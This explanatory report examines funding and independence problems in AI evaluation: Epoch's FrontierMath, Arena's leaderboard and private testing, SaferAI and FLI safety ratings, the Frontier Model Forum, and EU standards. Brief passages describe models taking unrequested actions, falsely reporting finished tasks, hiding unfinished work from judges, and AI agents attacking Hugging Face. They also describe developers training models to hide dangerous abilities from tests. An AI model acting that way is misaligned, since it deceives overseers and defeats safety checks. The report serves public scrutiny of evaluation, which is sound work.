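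Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. By then, OpenAI had commissioned harder problems. By 2026, FrontierMath had 50 exceptionally difficult problems besides the original 300, with only 12 open to the public. Our World in Data, which republishes the scores, states next to them that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

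Those changes deal with secrecy, but Epoch did not promise to refuse developers' money or to keep ownership of the questions they pay for. Being a nonprofit with no shareholders had not protected Epoch, because it still needed money for an expensive project and got it from a company that also wanted to use the test.

### From Berkeley project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models respond, and the visitor votes for the better answer. In April 2025 the organisers announced that they were forming a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. LMArena said at the time that it had not "fully worked out the business model", but it knew AI companies wanted neutral evaluations to speed up their work.

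Investors did not wait for the details.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Lead investors | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | a16z, UC Investments | No paid service yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | Felicis, UC Investments | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures | Over $100 million |

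SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed the first valuation to the leaderboard's transparency and neutrality. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) gives the terms of the latest round. UC Investments manages the University of California's money, so the university system that hosted the project now owns part of the company.

The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service LMArena launched in September 2025. The company offered it to AI developers and other businesses as a detailed analysis of how models perform with real users. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June. The public site is still free, and its visitors vote without pay. They had cast 82 million votes by June, according to the research firm Sacra.

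Arena earns money from companies it also ranks. Sacra notes that Arena's growth depends on how actively AI developers test and release models, because customers pay by the volume of comparisons, votes and prompts.

### How votes become a ranking

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a score, such that the chance of model A beating model B is

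1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400)).

A should win 64% of the votes with a lead of 100 points, and just under 52% with a lead of 11. A computer finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes, so two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Chatbot Arena's scoring method assumes that the votes behind each score are an unbiased sample. A developer breaks this assumption if it tests many versions and publishes only the highest-scoring one.

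### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of its authors, including the lead author, disclosed that they work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their co-authors come from several universities and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI.

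Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google had tested ten since January. Academic laboratories had tested none, which led the researchers to believe that only some providers knew they could submit several versions. A developer could see each version's score, and the scores of versions it didn't release stayed private.

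In early April a Llama 4 model called Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, which puzzled users who had tried it and found it unimpressive. The version on the leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

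Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit of picking the best version by running simulations and by submitting real models. The paper reports the simulation results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the detailed description gives about 50 points from testing 20. In the real tests, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

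Arena's organisers replied that the benefit was much smaller. In their own simulation, based on real votes, they found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, their technical objection, argues that the original simulation drew random scores, so the size of the gain depended on how widely Singh and colleagues chose to spread them.

A rough calculation supports the organisers on luck. Suppose that a developer submits identical copies of a model, each of which faces equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, and there are no ties. The luckiest copy would on average score this far above its true level:

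| Votes for each copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 points | 17 points | 22 points | 25 points |
| 3,000 | 4 points | 10 points | 13 points | 14 points |

Most of a gain of 50 or 100 points would therefore have to come from real differences between the versions. Any gain from luck also fades as new users vote on the released model. The organisers see nothing wrong with gains like these, because they think a good benchmark should help a developer find its best model.

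But the best version for Arena's voters is not always the best for everyone else, as users found with Maverick. Private testing gives a developer many chances to find the style that voters like. The experiments with real models do not establish how much this raises a score. Even the 38-point gap between the two larger models could be partly luck, because their margins of error overlapped.

The organisers stressed that they published a score only for the model that a developer released. Willison thought this missed the most interesting criticism, which was that a developer could still pick its best-scoring model and keep the other scores private, so readers couldn't tell whether a second-place model was the company's first attempt or its twenty-seventh.

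### Data from the voters

Private testing also gives developers training data, because a provider that runs its own model can keep the requests people send it during comparisons. When Cohere went from one version on the leaderboard to three, the share of requests it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights had received less than a third combined.

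To measure how much Arena data helps, researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on a separate test called ArenaHard. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks, which suggests it learned to do well on this kind of test without becoming much more capable in general.

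The organisers object that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge, so it can't show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues answer that results on the two usually agree closely. This agreement is reassuring for ordinary models, but it may not hold for a model trained specifically on this kind of data.

### What the organisers changed

The organisers denied that private testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. They had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, any provider could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and they had tested nine for Cohere itself in 2025. But they agreed to state more clearly that providers could test several versions.

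LMArena's first new rule marked a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. In September 2025, LMArena extended the rule to every model that had first appeared anonymously, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The rule helps against lucky scores because votes cast after a model's release gradually correct them.

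By April 2026, Arena also had a rule that might have prevented the confusion over Llama 4. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score published before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

However, Arena has adopted only part of what Singh and colleagues asked for. A later version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows selective reporting.

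| Recommendation | Arena's later policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the developer sees private scores, and it can withdraw a version early |
| Limit the number of private versions | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments and a statistical correction |
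| List every retired model | Adopted |

Private testing on Chatbot Arena began before its organisers announced a company. Meta's 27 tests took place in March 2025, the month before that announcement and six months before the organisers launched a paid service. They may already have been thinking about a business, but the policy on unreleased models was a year old by then. The organisers of a university project also had reason to please the largest developers, since a leaderboard without their models would attract few visitors.

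Becoming a company has made private testing harder for Arena to give up. Singh and colleagues suggested limiting developers to three private versions at a time. If developers now pay for these tests by volume, that limit would reduce Arena's sales. Publishing every score might also lead some customers to test elsewhere.

### An alignment ranking with the same customers

In October 2026, along with its latest funding, Arena released an Alignment Index. It assesses whether a model takes actions that the user didn't request, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely reports that it has finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the first ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena argued that fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested, and that a neutral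 third party needs to check their behaviour in real use.

Arena has good reason to use real tasks, because a model can't easily distinguish them from a test. But selective reporting could distort an alignment ranking in the same way as a capability ranking. If developers can privately try many versions against the index, they can release the one that looks best behaved. That version might have scored well partly by luck, or because it had become better at hiding unfinished work from the people who judge it. The second is worse, because new votes would not correct it.

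The comparison with safety testing has limits. Users noticed that Maverick was overrated because they could try it themselves, but few people could or should check whether a model can help someone build a pathogen. Developers also want a high score in mathematics, whereas a low score for dangerous abilities may let them release a model sooner. A developer that saw the pathogen questions early could train its model to refuse them while leaving the underlying knowledge intact. It could also make less effort to draw the ability out, which neither mathematics tests nor popularity rankings reward.

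### Safeguards for either kind of organisation

Epoch could have avoided most of its trouble by insisting on one contract term, the right to name its sponsor and describe the sponsor's access from the first day. A company could insist on this too. Under AEF-1's rule on disclosing financial dependence, FrontierMath's readers would have known who was paying, though the mathematicians needed to know earlier, before they agreed to write problems.

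OpenAI would have kept its advantage over its competitors even with disclosure. To remove that advantage, Epoch would have had to keep the questions to itself or give every developer the same access. Both options make a benchmark less valuable to a sponsor, so Epoch might have needed a foundation or government to pay for it.

The most useful rule for Arena would be to publish every private result once a developer releases a model from the same family. Developers have a legitimate reason to keep an unreleased product secret, but this reason is much weaker after release. If they still objected to naming each version, Arena could publish the number of versions tested and the range of their scores. Readers would then know whether a model's score came from one attempt or from the best of 27.

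## Nonprofit safety ratings and their donors: SaferAI and the AI Safety Index

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a larger American one, grade AI companies on safety without working for them. Each chooses which companies to grade, writes its own criteria and publishes the results without asking permission. They rely mostly on documents the companies have made public, so a company can't punish a bad grade by withdrawing access or cancelling a contract.

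Donors pay for the ratings, and some have also invested in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given money to SaferAI and helped found FLI. He also led the first large investment in Anthropic, which ranks first in both ratings.

### SaferAI's marks for written promises

SaferAI grades the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will handle catastrophic risks. Its first ratings used a five-point scale, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* reported that every company was far from "strong", which required a score above four. SaferAI now uses percentages.

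In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Under the criteria, a company should make promises that outsiders could check. It should first state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then pair each measure of danger with a measure of protection. For instance, it might promise that once a model can help a novice with a certain share of the steps in making a pathogen, the model's filters will block a stated share of requests for such help. If the company can't meet the protection target, it should pause development or release until it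 can.

Anthropic scored highest on these criteria, with 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best competitor's practice on each criterion.

| Area | Median company | Copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
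| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Companies might object that nuclear power had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. This defence is strongest for setting limits on risk, where even the companies' best practices combined score only 28%. It is much weaker for governance, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a senior risk officer or involve its internal auditors. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

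SaferAI's method rewards companies for making a promise, whether or not they keep it. Still, the ratings give companies a reason to be specific, which California law may discourage. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might prefer vague wording.

### How FLI's panel grades companies

FLI's index covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators include outside testing before release, whistleblower protection, safety benchmark scores and, for the first time, military use. FLI chose the companies partly by their positions on Arena's leaderboard, and also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

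FLI's staff gathered the evidence from public sources and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, all volunteers, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. FLI averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six area scores, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as zero.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
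|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the first five places. This is partly because answering is one of the 37 indicators, and because the answers supply evidence that is missing for companies that don't respond. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to answer. xAI, which had taken part before, did not respond this time and fell from fourth place to seventh.

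FLI can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. The experts received the evidence on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI scored highest in risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's grade was only a C+, but the experts could not have learned from public documents that OpenAI ran some of its tests without monitoring the models' reasoning.

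FLI hopes that the grades will create "reputational pressure" on companies. Five companies answered the survey for the July edition, the same number as for the previous edition, which covered eight companies (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But five companies, including Meta, published or updated frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the law may have had more influence than the index. Despite the index, the highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

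### A grader that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns for laws on the companies it grades, and poor grades help it make the case for them. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for state and federal AI safety rules. It also promotes the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable.

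Some of FLI's political aims appear in the index. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed the Statement, and another covers its stance on AI safety regulation. A company with an excellent safety programme could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with FLI about policy.

Endorsing the Statement probably has little effect on a company's overall score. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas, so with equal weights it would change the score by at most about 0.07 points. That could decide whether Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud ranks fifth, but it couldn't erase Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI. An expert who cared a lot about the Statement could have given it more weight, but readers can't check because FLI keeps the individual grades confidential.

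FLI's best-known donors don't seem to have bought favourable grades. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the largest known gift to FLI in 2021, in tokens then worth more than $600 million. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015, and his company xAI now has an F.

### Tallinn's grants and his stake in Anthropic

Much of Tallinn's giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which publishes a list of its grants. He gave SaferAI $214,000 in 2022, $95,000 in 2024 and $200,000 in 2025, with up to $111,000 more if SaferAI raised money elsewhere. The 2026 list includes no grant to SaferAI.

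Tallinn also led Anthropic's first funding round, which Anthropic (2021) put at $124 million, and the company later named him among the investors in its next round. Any shares he has kept are now worth far more than he paid, and a good reputation for safety helps Anthropic win customers.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, calls Tallinn SaferAI's primary funder. Outsiders can't confirm this because, according to a grant page on Manifund, a website that channels donations to small projects, SaferAI can't publicly disclose a detailed list of its funders. The page also says that SaferAI's executive director drew no salary and lived on other grants, so a full account of SaferAI's interests would have to include whoever funded those grants. The essay adds that an Anthropic researcher, whom it does not name, sits on SaferAI's advisory board and gives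 input on the ratings. It found no published conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI.

SaferAI has nevertheless been hard on Anthropic. In 2024 it complained that Anthropic had replaced precise safety thresholds with vaguer descriptions, and cut the company's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of five. Anthropic's later score of 34% is equivalent to 1.7, but SaferAI had changed its criteria by then, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Tallinn's other grants don't look like an attempt to protect his investment either. In 2026 he gave about $1 million to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful models, including Anthropic's.

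The downgrades are good evidence that SaferAI is willing to criticise Anthropic, but they can't rule out a smaller bias in the ranking. In mid-2025 Anthropic led OpenAI by only 35% to 33%, and generous marks on two or three criteria could produce a gap of that size. SaferAI publishes its reasons for every mark, so a sceptic could easily check for this bias by re-scoring Anthropic's framework from the same passages.

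FLI's index is less independent of SaferAI's ratings than it appears. FLI took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, though FLI's experts did all the grading. FLI also drew on research by AI Lab Watch and benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, and Tallinn has funded both. The two ratings both rank Anthropic first, partly on the basis of the same work.

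Tallinn has also supported groups connected to at least four of the seven experts on FLI's panel:

| Expert | Group | Grants from Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Center for Human-Compatible AI, partly through a partner charity | About $1.8 million, 2020–2023 |
| David Krueger | His former research group at Cambridge | $1 million, 2021 |
| Sneha Revanur | Encode | $566,000, 2024–2025 |
| Robert Trager | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | $311,000, 2025 |

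These grants create a documented conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that it changed a grade. The grants went to organisations, most of them within universities, and several are years old. The experts may not think of Tallinn as an Anthropic investor, and the panel criticised Anthropic for its military work and for retreating from its pause commitment. Still, FLI says it chose experts without conflicts of interest, and a reader who trusts that statement would want to know about the grants.

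### A field with few donors

A grader that wanted to avoid Tallinn's money would have few other funders. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first funding round.

Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding vary widely. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the funder's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million, or 30 to 40% of the funding it could trace. *Longtermist Funders*, a wiki page, uses the same total but calls it about 60% of external funding. The share depends on whether the count includes government grants and the companies' own research, and neither source is strong enough to settle the question. Coefficient Giving has argued in a post that AI safety needs more funders.

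Several evaluators have donors in common. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters for 2025. Tallinn offered METR up to $2.2 million in 2026, most of it conditional on METR raising money elsewhere. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't mention investors such as Tallinn. However, his offer equals only about 3% of the commitments METR announced in August, so METR could easily manage without it.

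In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz also began giving through the same process. Both contributed to more than half of the grants on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for that year. Sharing the work of assessing applicants saves time, but a group that makes a bad impression may now lose both donors at once.

This kind of income can be very uneven. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites tax filings from Redwood Research, whose staff helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, that show revenue of about $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, a year in which it spent $2.9 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list shows a similar drop, with more than $1 million for Redwood in both 2022 and 2023 and nothing since. The fall was probably less severe than it looks, because American nonprofits often record a grant that covers several years as revenue in the year the donor commits to it. Redwood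 had savings to spend and kept working. These figures don't suggest that a donor was punishing Redwood, but a group with one or two large donors has to consider their opinion before every renewal.

Anthropic's founders could soon become much larger donors than either Tallinn or Moskovitz. In January 2026 all seven pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion, based on reported shareholdings and the company's valuation at the time. The founders did not name any recipients, and most of the money may go to causes unrelated to AI. But if 1% went to AI safety, that would exceed Coefficient Giving's estimated total spending on the field since 2017.

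Groups that evaluate Anthropic will have to decide whether to accept this money. A ban on gifts from developers' employees might not be enough, because a founder could give to a large foundation, which could then make a grant to SaferAI. The foundation would choose the recipient, which weakens the founder's influence, but SaferAI would still know where the money came from. A stricter rule would cap the share of a grader's income that comes from any one developer's wealth, whether directly or through foundations.

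Anthropic already has a personal link to the field's largest funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025, after he had left the funder. The essay found no evidence that his job had influenced any grants.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to ask its critics about their funding. It sent them to at least seven nonprofits, including FLI, Encode and a small watchdog called The Midas Project, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring.

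OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether they were coordinating with him. OpenAI had some basis for asking, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring and FLI had once received money from him.

The recipients objected that OpenAI had asked for far more than a list of donors. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that demanded his private messages about a California AI safety bill, which Encode supported. He also said Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of the group's conversations about the restructuring with journalists, politicians and former employees. He later reported that insurers had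 refused to cover his organisation because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

The public grant list links both groups to a different rival, Anthropic, through its investor Tallinn, who gave Encode $516,000 in 2025 and The Midas Project $31,000 in 2024. This doesn't show that he asked either group to criticise OpenAI, and anyone could have found the grants without a subpoena. If nonprofits that judge companies published all their large donors, developers would have a weaker excuse for demanding private messages to find out who funds them.

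The better-funded critics continued to criticize OpenAI after the subpoenas. Encode later co-wrote a long review of OpenAI's restructuring in 2026, and FLI's panel lowered OpenAI's grade from C+ to C, though OpenAI still answered FLI's survey. A group as small as The Midas Project is less able to pay legal bills or operate without insurance, and others of its size may have decided to avoid the subject.

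The dispute also created a conflict of interest on FLI's panel. Revanur, Encode's president, helped grade companies for the 2026 index less than a year after OpenAI subpoenaed her organisation. FLI does not disclose which experts graded which areas. It has a good reason to keep individual grades confidential, since a company that subpoenas its critics might also pressure an expert who gave it a failing grade. FLI could still protect the experts if it excluded Revanur from grading OpenAI and published the highest and lowest grades each company received in each area.

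## Nonprofits run by the industry: the Frontier Model Forum and Europe's AI standards committee

SaferAI and FLI are nonprofits that rate developers with donors' money. The Frontier Model Forum is also a nonprofit, but developers fund it and their employees fill its board. Koivula and Tlaie would ask this trade association to help start their AI Assessment Fund. In Europe, company employees also help write the technical standards for the EU's AI Act, on a committee that belongs to two nonprofit standards bodies.

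### Six developers and their association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Member fees fund the Forum and representatives of the members oversee it, according to its *Our mission*. A copy of its tax return published by Siviq shows $2 million in membership dues and $1,096 in other income for the year to June 2024. Revenue reached $3 million the following year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Both totals would fit a fee of $500,000 per company, first from four members and then from six. If so, each member now supplies about 17% of the income.

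Each voting member can appoint one director. Most of the six company representatives listed in the annual report work in policy, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs.

The Forum's tax return for its first year nevertheless lists four of the five voting directors as independent. The fifth was the Forum's executive director, so the other four were the companies' representatives. The IRS mainly looks at whether a director receives money from the nonprofit itself, and these four were paid only by their employers. A director can therefore count as independent while working full-time for a company whose safety practices the Forum writes about.

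The Frontier Model Forum's founders planned a role for outsiders, promising in *Our purpose* an advisory board with a range of backgrounds and perspectives. An older version of the forum's governance page also described a global advisory board, but the current version mentions only the members' board. Evaluators, universities and consumer groups can't gain influence by joining, either, because the forum's *Membership* criteria require a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

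The Frontier Model Forum says it does not lobby, though it does comment on government drafts. In September 2025 it responded to an outline of a testing standard from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Trade associations do this routinely, and standards writers need to hear from the companies that will use the standard. But NIST should read the response as the view of six developers, even though it comes from a nonprofit with a safety mission.

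### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum's founding members and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn, set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund in late 2023 to support outside research. Its first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and its second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. One grant helped the nonprofit SecureBio build a test of whether AI models can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. The test has 322 questions, some with original micrographs. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. A single company might not have paid for such a test, since its competitors would benefit too.

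A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over and awarded the second round of grants itself that November. Developers' representatives now oversee the organisation that decides which outside safety researchers get the money. The grants can still be good, and a test of virology skills could embarrass any of the members. However, an applicant who wanted to investigate how a member treats its evaluators might expect the Forum to be less receptive than Meridian was.

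The proposed AI Assessment Fund would need stronger protection than the AI Safety Fund had, because it would pay for assessments of its own contributors. The AI Safety Fund began with an independent administrator but had no lasting arrangement for replacing that administrator when it closed.

### When outside checks are "appropriate"

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025) describes how members use outside evaluators and distinguishes three purposes. An evaluator can confirm a developer's own work by repeating tests or checking the reasoning, test the model with different methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens.

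Much of the technical advice is good. It explains that a test of biological knowledge may measure general science instead of the ability to make a weapon, and that repeating a test can expose errors in the original. It also acknowledges that reviewers who see only documents learn how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

The report recommends outside checks "where appropriate" but does not require one in any particular case. It calls them especially valuable when a model is near or past a danger threshold, when a developer introduces new safeguards, and in specialised or classified subjects. Developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so in practice they decide whether, when and how deeply to involve them.

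| Question | Answer in the report |
|---|---|
| Who decides whether and when to check? | The developer |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer |
| Who pays? | No rule; funding models are a subject for further work |
| Who grants access? | The developer, which should share only the minimum information necessary |
| Who controls publication? | No rule; ways to share findings are a subject for further work |

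A weakness of this approach is that it relies on the developer's internal tests. The developer uses these tests to judge how close a model is to a danger threshold, and the report suggests that lighter checks may be enough for models far from one. If the tests miss a dangerous ability because the testers wrote poor prompts, the developer will conclude that the model is safe and needs little outside checking, which makes the mistake less likely to be caught. A fixed schedule for outside checks, or a trigger such as the amount of computing power used in training, would not depend on the developer's tests being right.

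The Frontier Model Forum also allows a developer's own staff to do open-ended assessments if they are independent enough of the team that did the original tests. Internal reviewers can be useful, as OpenAI's safety committee may be, but they aren't third parties.

The report recommends clear methods and comprehensive reporting of results but doesn't specify who should receive the results. It also expects assessors to sign confidentiality agreements. A developer could therefore follow the advice and still keep a damning assessment private. Under AEF-1, the standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, readers of an evaluation would at least learn what limits applied to its publication. METR's contracts let it reveal that a company has removed something.

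The report describes members' current practices and explicitly does not set a standard. It also does not cover audits or regulatory compliance. A description may be all that six competitors could agree on. But if lawmakers or other developers treat the report as the industry's best practice, they will adopt a system in which the developer makes nearly every decision.

### A plan to certify auditors

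Three of the Forum's members now want a body with more authority. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still unclear.

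The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modeled it on FINRA, the nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. The law generally requires brokers to belong to FINRA, and the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the White House. Without oversight or compulsory membership, the new body would lack what lets FINRA discipline a firm that would rather leave.

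Companies may hire auditors before the standards are ready. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. The three companies will choose and pay their auditors. If the new body later certifies these auditors, the companies will also help decide who qualifies, so an auditor that offended them could lose its certificate as well as its client.

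### How a European standard gains legal effect

The EU gives privately written standards a formal place in its law. CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for most European standards, are nonprofit associations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. A standard gains legal effect in four steps:

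1. The European Commission formally asks for standards on particular legal requirements.
2. The committee drafts them, invites public comments and puts them to the national bodies for approval.
3. The Commission checks whether each standard covers the law's requirements and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
4. A company that meets a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators presume it complies with the requirements the standard covers.

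Companies may ignore the standard, but then they have to show in some other way that they comply. Most will prefer to follow the standard because it sets out what is enough to comply. An authority can still challenge a company that follows it, but the authority has to show that the company doesn't comply.

The Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The standards cover areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Frontier developers have a separate code of practice for their general-purpose models, although the AI Act also allows standards for these models.

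The standards also affect who checks some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. A provider that fully applies listed standards can assess itself. If it doesn't, or if no such standards exist, it must use an outside assessor. For most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess themselves whether or not they apply the standards. A vague standard could therefore give a company a legal presumption in its favour based on its own judgement.

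### Who writes the drafts

National standards bodies nominate the experts who draft the standards. Employers usually pay the experts' salaries and travel, and some national bodies charge for taking part. A multinational company can put forward employees in several countries, while a small charity may struggle to send one person.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted JTC 21's members by employer in January 2025. It found that 55% of the 143 members (almost 80 people) worked for companies or consultancies and 9% (about 13 people) worked for civil society organisations.

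A headcount by employer is a rough measure of influence. Some consultants may advise public bodies or small firms, and companies disagree with one another, since a hospital that buys AI wants different rules from the firm that sells it. One active expert can also shape a draft more than ten who rarely attend. National bodies, not companies, vote on whether to approve a standard. Since 2023, only national bodies from the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area can make the main decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

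That last safeguard is weaker than it looks because a national body usually forms its position in its own committee, where companies may again supply most of the members. The drafters have also settled hundreds of technical details before the vote, and a delegation without AI specialists can hardly reopen them. The EU subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in standards work, but they can only comment on drafts, not vote on them.

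### The case for industry-written standards

Standards writers need information that only developers have, such as how a model behaves during training or what a proposed test would cost to run. Developers may share more of this with other engineers than with a regulator. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. They seem unlikely to share the same information with a campaign group.

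Companies are also more likely to adopt a standard they helped to write, because they have already raised their objections and their engineers understand it. UL's standards arm relies on this when it puts manufacturers on committees with regulators and users. Companies also pay for most of the work. If they withdrew their experts, governments would have to hire replacements from a small pool, many of whom already work for those companies.

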